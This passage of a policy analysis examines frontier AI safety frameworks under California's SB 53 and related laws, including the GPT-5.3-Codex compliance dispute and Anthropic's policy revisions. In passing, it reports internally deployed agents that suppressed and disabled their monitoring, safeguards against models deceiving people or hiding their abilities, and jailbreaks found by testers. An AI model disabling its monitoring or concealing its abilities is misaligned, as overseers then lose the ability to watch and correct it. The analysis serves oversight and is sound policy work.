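A model that scored 49 could therefore have a true rate slightly above the limit. As with the biology test in the previous section, the protocol would have to state whether the average or the upper end of the range is compared with the limit.

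The trigger for new evaluations in Google's Frontier Safety Framework is harder to check. Gallagher quotes a commitment to run them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

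The score alone does not prove this, because a model can do much better on reasoning puzzles with more computing time per answer. But the commitment concerns performance, whichever model produces it, and a score that nearly triples looks material on any ordinary reading. Google could reply that skill at abstract puzzles is weak evidence of skill with weapons or hacking. The quoted phrase does not specify which kind of performance matters.

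Clear thresholds also put pressure on the people who measure abilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has written that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially damaging slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, when a company judges its own tests, this pressure can be strongest where a rule gives it little discretion.

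### Security of model weights

Commitments on weight security are harder to check from outside. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI describes a "defense-in-depth approach to protecting our model weights", combining access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring. The passage does not specify which attackers these measures should stop or what test they must pass. It also refers to the theft of weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from July 2025. OpenAI seems to have copied the text from an older document, so it may not describe the company's security in February 2026.

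Other developers have been more specific about attackers. In its August 2025 protocol, xAI claimed its security was sufficient to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a government. Google's September 2025 framework links its thresholds to recommended security levels from the research organisation RAND, whose scale ranks security by the attackers it can stop, from amateur hackers to the best-resourced states. Meta was less specific in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, where it promised to protect its most dangerous category of model against theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. An investigator would struggle to prove a breach of that promise, because Meta would know better than anyone outside the company what was practicable.

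If a protocol names the kind of attacker its defences are meant to stop, an auditor can test whether they do. An ordinary reader can do little to check, because they cannot attempt a break-in and the developer has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences.

### Risks from internal use

Internal use is the newest of these subjects in most protocols. Meta's 2025 framework allowed only a core research team to access a high-risk model. An auditor could check this fairly well by comparing the access list with the team's membership. Google's framework of September 2025 extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

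OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes a specific weakness in the company's monitoring of its internally deployed models. The monitoring had been running for five months and covered all internal use of Codex through OpenAI's standard software. But it was asynchronous, meaning it examined activity after the event, so OpenAI acknowledged that it would not prevent harm in a way adequate for a "Safeguards Report", its formal case that safeguards are sufficient. This disclosure is specific enough for readers to use, and it became central to the first public dispute over compliance with SB 53.

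### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in an X post quoted by Fortune (2026). According to the system card, however, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

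The Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, as Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place, and argued that this failure would also violate SB 53.

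OpenAI said that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It based its defence on a note in the system card published with the model. There, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could seem to require the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

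The two readings lead to opposite results:

- On the Midas Project's reading, the High rating is enough by itself. OpenAI gave the model that rating and described its internal monitoring as inadequate for a Safeguards Report, so a breach looks likely.
- On OpenAI's reading, the rule has two conditions. The company judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy, so the duty never arose.

When a protocol mentions two abilities occurring together, it may be explaining why a safeguard exists or limiting when the safeguard applies. A rule written so that outsiders could check it would make clear which was meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the existing documents were clear enough, and objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven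 Adler, also found the language unambiguous.

Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defence depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well. In the card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluation of this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests tasks carried out through a command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that these tests and the judgement of internal experts had shown no such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

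The card also contains some evidence that makes a confident finding of no long-range autonomy harder to accept. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex and observed it still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This does not prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI understands the term, and OpenAI does not state in the card how much help the testers gave the model.

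OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently for the two conditions. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If the company had been cautious about both, the safeguards would have been required even under its own reading of the protocol. A protocol could prevent this inconsistency by specifying what to assume when a test is inconclusive.

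A court would have to decide how to read the ambiguous clause, and general legal principles could support either side. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also tend to interpret penalty laws narrowly, which would help it. A protocol under SB 53 resembles a contract in that a company writes it, and a penalty law in that the state can punish a breach.

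No official finding on the allegation appears to have been published by 4 December 2026. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws, but it would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack in July, and at the end of September it issued a subpoena and said that it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

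California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. To win on nuisance, the state would need to show that OpenAI's conduct endangered the public, which does not depend on what the Preparedness Framework means. The case may therefore end without a ruling on how precise a protocol must be.

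The suit does return to internal use. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. He cites the company's October disclosure that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports it has published since the attack.

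Fortune (2026) reported in July that Calvin thought the model involved in the Hugging Face attack had met the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI must have certain safeguards in place before development can continue. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed on what he called a plain reading. Their argument has the same weakness as the February allegation, because the definition leaves much to judgement and OpenAI decides when a model has met it.

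### What the grading studies found

Several groups have compared protocols systematically. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated several times, covers twelve companies and records whether each one's protocol addresses subjects such as capability thresholds, weight security and the conditions for halting development. It quotes the relevant passages but does not score them, so it is more useful for finding commitments than for judging them.

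*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 per cent, so even the highest-scoring company could improve considerably by copying its competitors. Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or specified the capabilities that would make it pause development.

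The scores depend on the choice of criteria. AI developers lack the decades of accident data that support numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power, so a company could reasonably argue that a precise figure for the probability of catastrophe would be invented. That argument does not apply to pause conditions, which a company can state in terms of test results.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including conduct and governance as well as written frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received a D or D−. These grades are a less direct measure of any one document than Stelling's scores, because good performance in other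 areas can raise a company's average.

Grading a protocol can show whether a commitment is missing or too vague to enforce, and whether competitors have been more precise, but not whether the company follows it. xAI set a numerical limit on lying, the kind of rule that graders reward, and still released a model well above that limit. Grading could even encourage companies to make promises they have no means of keeping, although the threat of penalties under SB 53 discourages such promises.

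System cards come closer to practice because they report results. For GPT-5.3-Codex, outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. They found six complete and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute separately spent about ten hours developing one that could extract a prohibited answer for 78 per cent of the items in a test set, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI decided that its testers' findings were no reason to delay the release, given the nature of the jailbreaks and its other safeguards.

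A reader can disagree with that decision, which most protocols don't make possible. But the developer still chooses what to test and report. For example, OpenAI's outside testers tested earlier models, from GPT-5.2-Thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex, and the company judged that the results would probably not change much for the released model.

Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, as finding that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain and external assessments of compliance were still limited. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 leaves outside audits optional, so the law does little to increase external assessment.

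### How much detail should the state require?

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California must make early, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. The authors expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Their approach relies on public bodies checking what companies disclose, which implies that disclosures need a minimum level of detail.

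Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, has defended SB 53's lack of prescription. In Gallagher's summary, he considers it arguably a strength because the technology changes so fast. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards but argues that the companies should not write them either. She points to financial auditing, in which auditors check public companies against accounting rules that a specialist non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes under the oversight of a federal regulator.

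The analogy is imperfect, since accountants had generations of shared practice to codify, while AI evaluators have only a few years of it. A standards body set up now would have to revise its rules often, and many of the experts it needed would already work for the developers.

California has begun to build some of the institutions anyway. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on his November recommendations, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had earlier proposed a similar system, in which licensed private bodies would compete to develop the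 technical methods.

Auditors alone would not solve the problem Gallagher identifies in Anthropic's case. She argues that an auditor would probably find that the company had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with.

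## Why must revisions be recorded?

Developers write their own protocols, and SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening a rule in its protocol as long as it follows its own procedure for changes and publishes any material change afterwards. The version on the company's website today may therefore differ from the one that applied when it released a particular model. To judge that release, a regulator needs the text that was in force that day and reliable evidence of the dates.

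The state publishes every amendment to a statute and keeps the old text, so it is easy to find the version in force at a given time. With a safety protocol, the company under investigation holds the old versions. General rules against destroying evidence apply once a company expects a lawsuit, but a routine deletion years earlier would probably not break them. A specific duty to keep old versions prohibits such deletions.

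### What a revision record can show

The record's most direct use is to prove a breach. Suppose a protocol required two outside assessments before each release through June, and only one from July. A release with one assessment would break the protocol in May but not in July. If only the July text survives, the state cannot prove the May breach. The record can also protect a developer that needs to show a stricter rule took effect only after a release.

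A dated record can also reveal that a developer relaxed a rule to let a particular model through. Take the biology test from the earlier example, Test B-4, in which a result of 10 points or more blocks release until further safeguards pass their own test. Suppose a new model scores 14 in February, and the developer then does the following:

| Date | What the developer does | Version the public can read |
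|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Raises the threshold from 10 points to 20 | Old |
| 10 March | Releases the model without further safeguards | Old |
| 31 March | Publishes the new version with a justification | New |

The developer has met SB 53's deadline, because 31 March is exactly 30 days after the change. It has also followed its own rule, since the threshold was 20 points on the day of release. But for the first three weeks after release, anyone who checks the website will find a threshold of 10 points. Readers may assume that the model passed this stricter test or, if they know its score, may accuse the developer of a breach that did not occur.

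SB 53 requires a transparency report by the day of release, with summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the other steps taken under the framework, but the report need not identify which version of the framework the developer used.

The dates in the table also have to be accurate. If the developer changed the threshold on 12 March but wrote "1 March" on the document, the release on 10 March broke the rule. The website would look the same whether the date was true or false, so an investigator could detect the backdating only from internal records, such as a signed approval or the file's edit history. Checking the 30-day deadline also requires those records, because the deadline runs from the date of the modification.

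Legislators could prevent the problem by requiring a developer to publish a weaker rule before relying on it. If a developer sometimes has to change its protocol quickly, that is mainly a reason to let it tighten rules at once. Gluck notes that even the present 30-day deadline for republishing may force companies to plan for quick revision cycles.

Investigators can use the same record to test public statements. If a spokesperson claimed on 10 March that the model had met the threshold in the company's published framework, the statement would be false. "We complied with our framework" would be true but could still mislead people who could read only the old version. To judge either statement, an investigator must know which version was in force and which was online.

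After an accident, the record helps investigators tell whether the developer followed its protocol. If it did and the model still caused harm, the protocol needs to change, but if it ignored a sound rule, the remedy is better enforcement. Investigators can also apply the old rule to the old test result. In the example, the 10-point threshold would have held the model back, which is useful evidence about where the threshold should be. Investigators can make this comparison only if both the rules and the test results have been kept.

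### What each law requires a developer to keep

SB 1047 had the most complete rule of the California bills. It would have required a developer to keep the full copy of its protocol, "including records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. The developer would have had to keep its test records for the same period, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. A regulator could then have established what the protocol required on any given date and what test evidence the developer had.

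SB 53 replaced this with a duty to publish. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it materially modifies the framework, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This is stricter than SB 1047, which had the same 30-day limit but did not require a justification. However, SB 53's only retention rule for protocols requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from published documents.

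| Law | Duty after a material change | What the developer must keep | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Publish and send to the Attorney General within 30 days | Full copy, with records and dates of revisions; test records | Model's time in use plus 5 years |
| SB 53 | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Information removed from published documents | 5 years |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Publish and send to two state authorities; no stated deadline | Full copy, with records and dates of revisions; test records | Deployment plus 5 years |
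| Amended RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | 5 years |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, and the full audit report | 5 years; for the audit report, deployment plus 5 years |
| EU code | Add a changelog; give the AI Office the new version within 5 business days | Earlier versions of each model's documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market |

The first RAISE Act required a full revision record, but New York, like California, dropped this requirement. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced it with SB 53's publication and redaction rules. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). However, the amended act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services require developers to send it their frameworks. If the office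 asked for every revision, it would build an archive that no company controlled.

Illinois also copied SB 53's rules in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires developers to have a framework from 1 January 2028. The act does not expressly require them to keep every earlier version of the framework, but its annual audit partly makes up for this. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the act's requirements, which include following the framework, and explain the reason for it. That is hard to do without knowing which version applied at each point in the year. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may not have kept every earlier version.

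The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more explicit about the record. Each update to a protocol must come with a changelog that explains how and why the text changed and gives a version number and date. A sample framework that METR (2025) drafted for the code has separate sections for record keeping, the events that trigger a reassessment, and a changelog. In the March example, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, would have received the new threshold by 8 March, two days before the release, but the public would still have had to wait.

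The ten-year rule in the table covers documentation about the model. It comes from the code's transparency chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces. This documentation could help establish what a developer put on the market, but not which safety threshold applied to it.

### When can a developer delete the record?

The retention periods end on very different dates. If a developer offered a model from 1 March 2026 to 1 September 2028, SB 1047 would have required it to keep the protocol, every revision and the test records until 1 September 2033, five years after withdrawing the model.

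SB 53 requires a developer to keep for five years any passage it redacts from the published copy of its framework, but the California Legislature did not specify when the five years begin. If a developer redacts a passage on 1 March 2026 and the period begins that day, it may delete the passage on 1 March 2031, two and a half years earlier than SB 1047 would have allowed. If the period begins when the developer replaces that version of the framework, it must keep the passage longer. An investigator could argue for the later start date because the redaction continues for as long as the document is online. The developer could reply that the law attaches the duty to the act of redacting.

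The uncertainty matters most for rules that a developer has dropped. If a passage stays in the framework and the developer redacts it in each new edition, each edition arguably starts a new five-year period. A passage that the developer deletes in 2027 gets no such renewal. On the shorter reading, the dropped rules are therefore the first to disappear, although they are the ones an investigator would most want to see.

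SB 53 sets no retention period for text that the developer published openly. Web archives and watchdog groups often save copies of published frameworks, but they cannot save redacted passages or unpublished changes. An archived copy also shows when the page was online, not when the developer began to apply the rule.

SB 1047's retention period is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the five years might never begin if copies remain in public use indefinitely. The first RAISE Act similarly required the record to be kept "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years", which could mean the particular model or any frontier model the company still offers. On the broader reading, a company that always had a model on the market could never delete its records. Storing a few old documents costs little, so keeping them too long is a smaller problem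 than losing them too early.

SB 53 imposes no general duty to log minor changes, and it does not define "material". The developer therefore makes the first judgement about whether a change is material, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how difficult that can be. If OpenAI's reading of the rule is right, the rewording it promised would be a clarification, but if the Midas Project's is right, it would remove a safeguard. A log of every change would let a regulator decide which edits were material instead of relying on the company's classification.

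### What a good log contains

Medical-device manufacturers have kept such logs for decades. An insulin pump manufacturer, for example, keeps written procedures for building and testing its pumps, and a small edit to one procedure can affect thousands of patients. From 1997 until February 2026, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's Quality System Regulation required a record of every change to these documents. Each record had to describe the change, identify the documents it affected, and include the approver's signature, the approval date and the date the change took effect.

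The regulation separated the last two dates because a manager may approve a new test on Monday that the factory cannot start using until Friday, and a pump made on Wednesday should meet the old test. An AI developer has the same problem when it approves a new threshold while a model is halfway through testing.

The agency has since replaced most of that regulation with an international standard, ISO 13485. It requires the people who approved a document to approve any change to it, unless the company designates others who have the relevant background information. This makes it harder for a sales department to loosen a test that engineers designed. The manufacturer must also keep at least one copy of each obsolete document for at least the lifetime of the devices made under it. SB 1047's retention rule similarly tied how long a record had to be kept to the life of the product.

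For the change on 1 March, a log on this pattern might read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Threshold on Test B-4 rises from 10 points to 20 |
| Documents affected | Protocol, section 4; release checklist |
| Approved by | Head of Safety Testing (signature) |
| Date of approval | 1 March 2026 |
| In effect from | 1 March 2026 |
| Reason | Graders found that 10-point gains did not produce workable plans |
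| Models under test | One model, score of 14 known since 24 February |

The last two rows go beyond the device regulation's list. The reason for a revision should be recorded when it is made because SB 53 requires the developer to publish a justification, and a note written at the time is better evidence than one written a month later. The final row would show whether the approver already knew that a model had failed the old test. That knowledge would give an investigator reason to ask for the graders' findings, though it would not prove bad faith, since the graders might have been right about the 10-point gains.

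The comparison with medical devices is limited because the Food and Drug Administration can inspect a factory's records, while SB 53 gives no agency a routine power to inspect a developer's. Device manufacturers also have to control many more documents than the few that make up an AI protocol, which weakens any claim that a complete log would be too burdensome for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

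### Penalties and false statements

SB 53 penalises a large developer that does any of the following:

- fails to comply with its own framework
- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
- fails to report a critical safety incident.

Only the Attorney General may sue. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, but the law does not explain how to count violations. If a developer promised a monthly security check and skipped it for a year, a court might find one violation or twelve, with a maximum penalty of $1 million or $12 million. If the revision record showed that the developer had properly dropped the monthly check at the end of June, only six months would count.

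The list does not include failure to keep redacted information. SB 53 itself sets no penalty for this failure, though the Attorney General might be able to pursue it under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general. The amended RAISE Act and the Illinois act also omit it, although both allow penalties of up to $3 million for each later violation. New York's first RAISE Act was much stricter, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of any duty in its main section, including the duty to keep the revision record, and up to $30 million for later violations.

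SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that breaks the first rule faces no fine under SB 53.

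A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a press officer states in April that the Test B-4 threshold is 10 points, because nobody told her it changed in March. She acted in good faith, but a court could still ask whether it was reasonable for the company to let her rely on an old version. A well-kept log would make it easier for the company to give staff the right text, so the company would have more difficulty explaining why it had not done so.

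New York's first RAISE Act prohibited only statements that a developer knew to be false or misleading. Under California's SB 53, the state does not have to prove knowledge, so a careless claim can be a violation. But the New York act expressly covered omissions. A developer that described its new threshold accurately but left out that the threshold had just doubled might have violated the New York act, whereas California would have to show that the omission made the statement misleading.

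### Does punishing deviation reward weak rules?

The penalties that encourage a developer to write vaguely also encourage it to write clear but weak rules. A developer with a 40-point threshold on Test B-4 is much less likely to cross it than one with a 10-point threshold, so it may face less legal risk while offering less protection.

A rough calculation shows the size of the incentive. Suppose a careful developer makes 20 checkable promises and has a 2 per cent chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. If the slips are independent, the chance of at least one is:

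1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent

The expected number of violations is 0.4 a year, so the expected penalty would be $400,000 a year if a court imposed the maximum every time. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need a framework. Penalties depend on severity, so an honest mistake with no effect on safety should cost far less. The fines alone are therefore a weak reason to avoid precise or demanding rules. A company's lawyers probably worry more about bad publicity and the use of a recorded breach in other lawsuits.

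But if a fine is too small to discourage companies from making precise promises, it is also too small to make them keep those promises. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. If following its protocol would cost that much, the company would save money by breaking it and paying the maximum penalty for one violation.

SB 1047 addressed the objection by making the quality of the protocol count. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how good its protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive. A developer that followed a weak protocol perfectly could still lose, and a minor departure from a demanding protocol did not rule out a finding of reasonable care. In its yearly compliance statement,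 signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, the developer also had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not prevent critical harm. An officer who signed that assessment would have found it harder to defend a threshold chosen only because it was easy to meet.

SB 53 has no equivalent, so it relies more on making changes public to guard against weak rules. A developer that materially weakens a rule must publish the new version and justify the change. Critics can then compare the two texts, and regulators can ask what the company knew at the time. This discourages developers from weakening a good protocol but does nothing about one that was weak from the start, because there is no change to justify. The requirement could also make a cautious company reluctant to adopt a strict rule that it might later have to relax in public.

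New York's amended act goes a little further than SB 53's framework provision, adding that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. An Illinois auditor will assess the developer's internal controls, but doesn't have to judge whether the thresholds are strict enough.

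## What have developers changed in their protocols so far?

Developers have both tightened and loosened their protocols. Anthropic and OpenAI have each relaxed rules that could have stopped a release, while adding duties to monitor their models or report on risk. Google DeepMind and xAI have each made their protocols stricter in at least one revision. Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow, although its summaries have sometimes made a change look smaller than it was.

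| Date | Developer | Change | Effect on the developer's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full evaluations due every six months, not three | Weaker on timing; Anthropic expects better tests |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Drops promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Weaker; Anthropic's web page presents the update as clarifying |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | New rules for releasing "High" models; persuasion removed | Disputed |
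| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers skilled insiders | Weaker; Anthropic calls it minor |
| August 2025 | xAI | Final protocol replaces a draft | Stronger |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Safety reviews extend to some internal use | Stronger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause pledge becomes conditional on competitors; regular risk reports begin | Weaker on stopping, stronger on disclosure |
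| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrower threshold for automated AI research | Weaker; Anthropic says it reflects the original intent |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Wider monitoring and isolation of models | Stronger in practice; revised framework still to come |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | 14-day wait before new models help build their successors | Stronger in practice; announced outside the policy |

### Anthropic's early revisions

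Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter measures for more dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic kept that pledge until 2026 but loosened several related rules.

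Anthropic made the first major revision to its policy in October 2024, after some small breaches. It disclosed on its policy page that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It responded partly by extending the interval between evaluations to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to rush. Large increases in computing power or training efficiency would still trigger an earlier evaluation. The disclosure lets outsiders see the breach, the new rule and the reason for it together.

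On the same page, Anthropic describes version 2.1, from March 2025, as "minor updates" clarifying its thresholds. The page does not mention that the company also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. That change is recorded in the changelog inside the policy. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into levels, so it preferred to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

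Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 14 May 2025, changed a footnote in the ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets out how well Anthropic must protect the weights of its more dangerous models. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government, from the attackers the standard must guard against. The new one excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic could therefore meet the standard without being able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights.

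The changelog gives two main reasons for the change. Anthropic's concern about weapons was that large numbers of people might use a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to allow this. It also thought that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. The first reason doesn't show that the risk from theft is negligible, because a single employee who leaked the weights online would give everyone a copy without safeguards.

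Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard just before having to meet it. The timing resembles the invented March example in the previous section. Anthropic did date and explain the change, but it did not mention in the changelog that it was about to put the standard into effect.

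### The end of the pause pledge

Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, made the largest change. Until then the policy had been, in the words of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company now promises to delay a model only in two situations, which appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

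- Anthropic has built, or will very soon build, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The duty to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match those competitors' safeguards and delay until it does.

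Anthropic remains free to pause in other situations, but it has not promised to.

Anthropic's reason is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

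Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the new version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of the company's safety decisions, including its support for SB 53 and its delay of a model called Mythos. This evidence of past behavior does not directly address Calvin's complaint about what Anthropic has promised to do. Mowshowitz reproduces both the criticisms and the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

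*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that gives its author's personal views rather than Anthropic's, offers a more direct defence. It argues that the old pledge was never as firm as people thought, because Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to amend the text publicly before going ahead without the promised safeguards. Now it can go ahead if it lacks clear evidence that its competitors are far behind. If it relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, it must explain them in a risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. But outsiders will rarely be able to check what Anthropic knows about competitors' unreleased models.

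Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining whether their benefits justify it. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model above the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from it that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request a review at other times and to approve the reviewers.

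### A moving threshold

Both promises to delay depend on the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has redefined twice since February. Under version 3.0, AI would meet the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noted that this could refer either to models' abilities or to researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 specified that it meant models' abilities. That is probably the harder test to meet because, as Anthropic notes, doubling research inputs does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic wrote on its policy page that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but the changelog mentions "some substantive changes".

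Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, narrowed the threshold again. Anthropic measures progress partly by "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency. In its example, normal progress multiplies this figure by 9 in a year, so double the rate would multiply it by:

9 × 9 = 81

Under the new text, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if the overall rate of progress is constant or slowing, however much AI contributes to it. For example, progress without AI tools might fall to a factor of 3 a year, and the tools might bring it back up to 3 × 3 = 9. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold would not be crossed because the overall rate had not risen.

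Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and that a steady overall pace gives little reason to expect it. This reasoning is coherent, but the narrower definition may also delay the duties tied to the threshold.

In August, Anthropic reported that the available signs suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed the private version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A result so close to 2 does not prove that Anthropic changed the definition to stay below the threshold, and four months later the company declared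 that it had met it.

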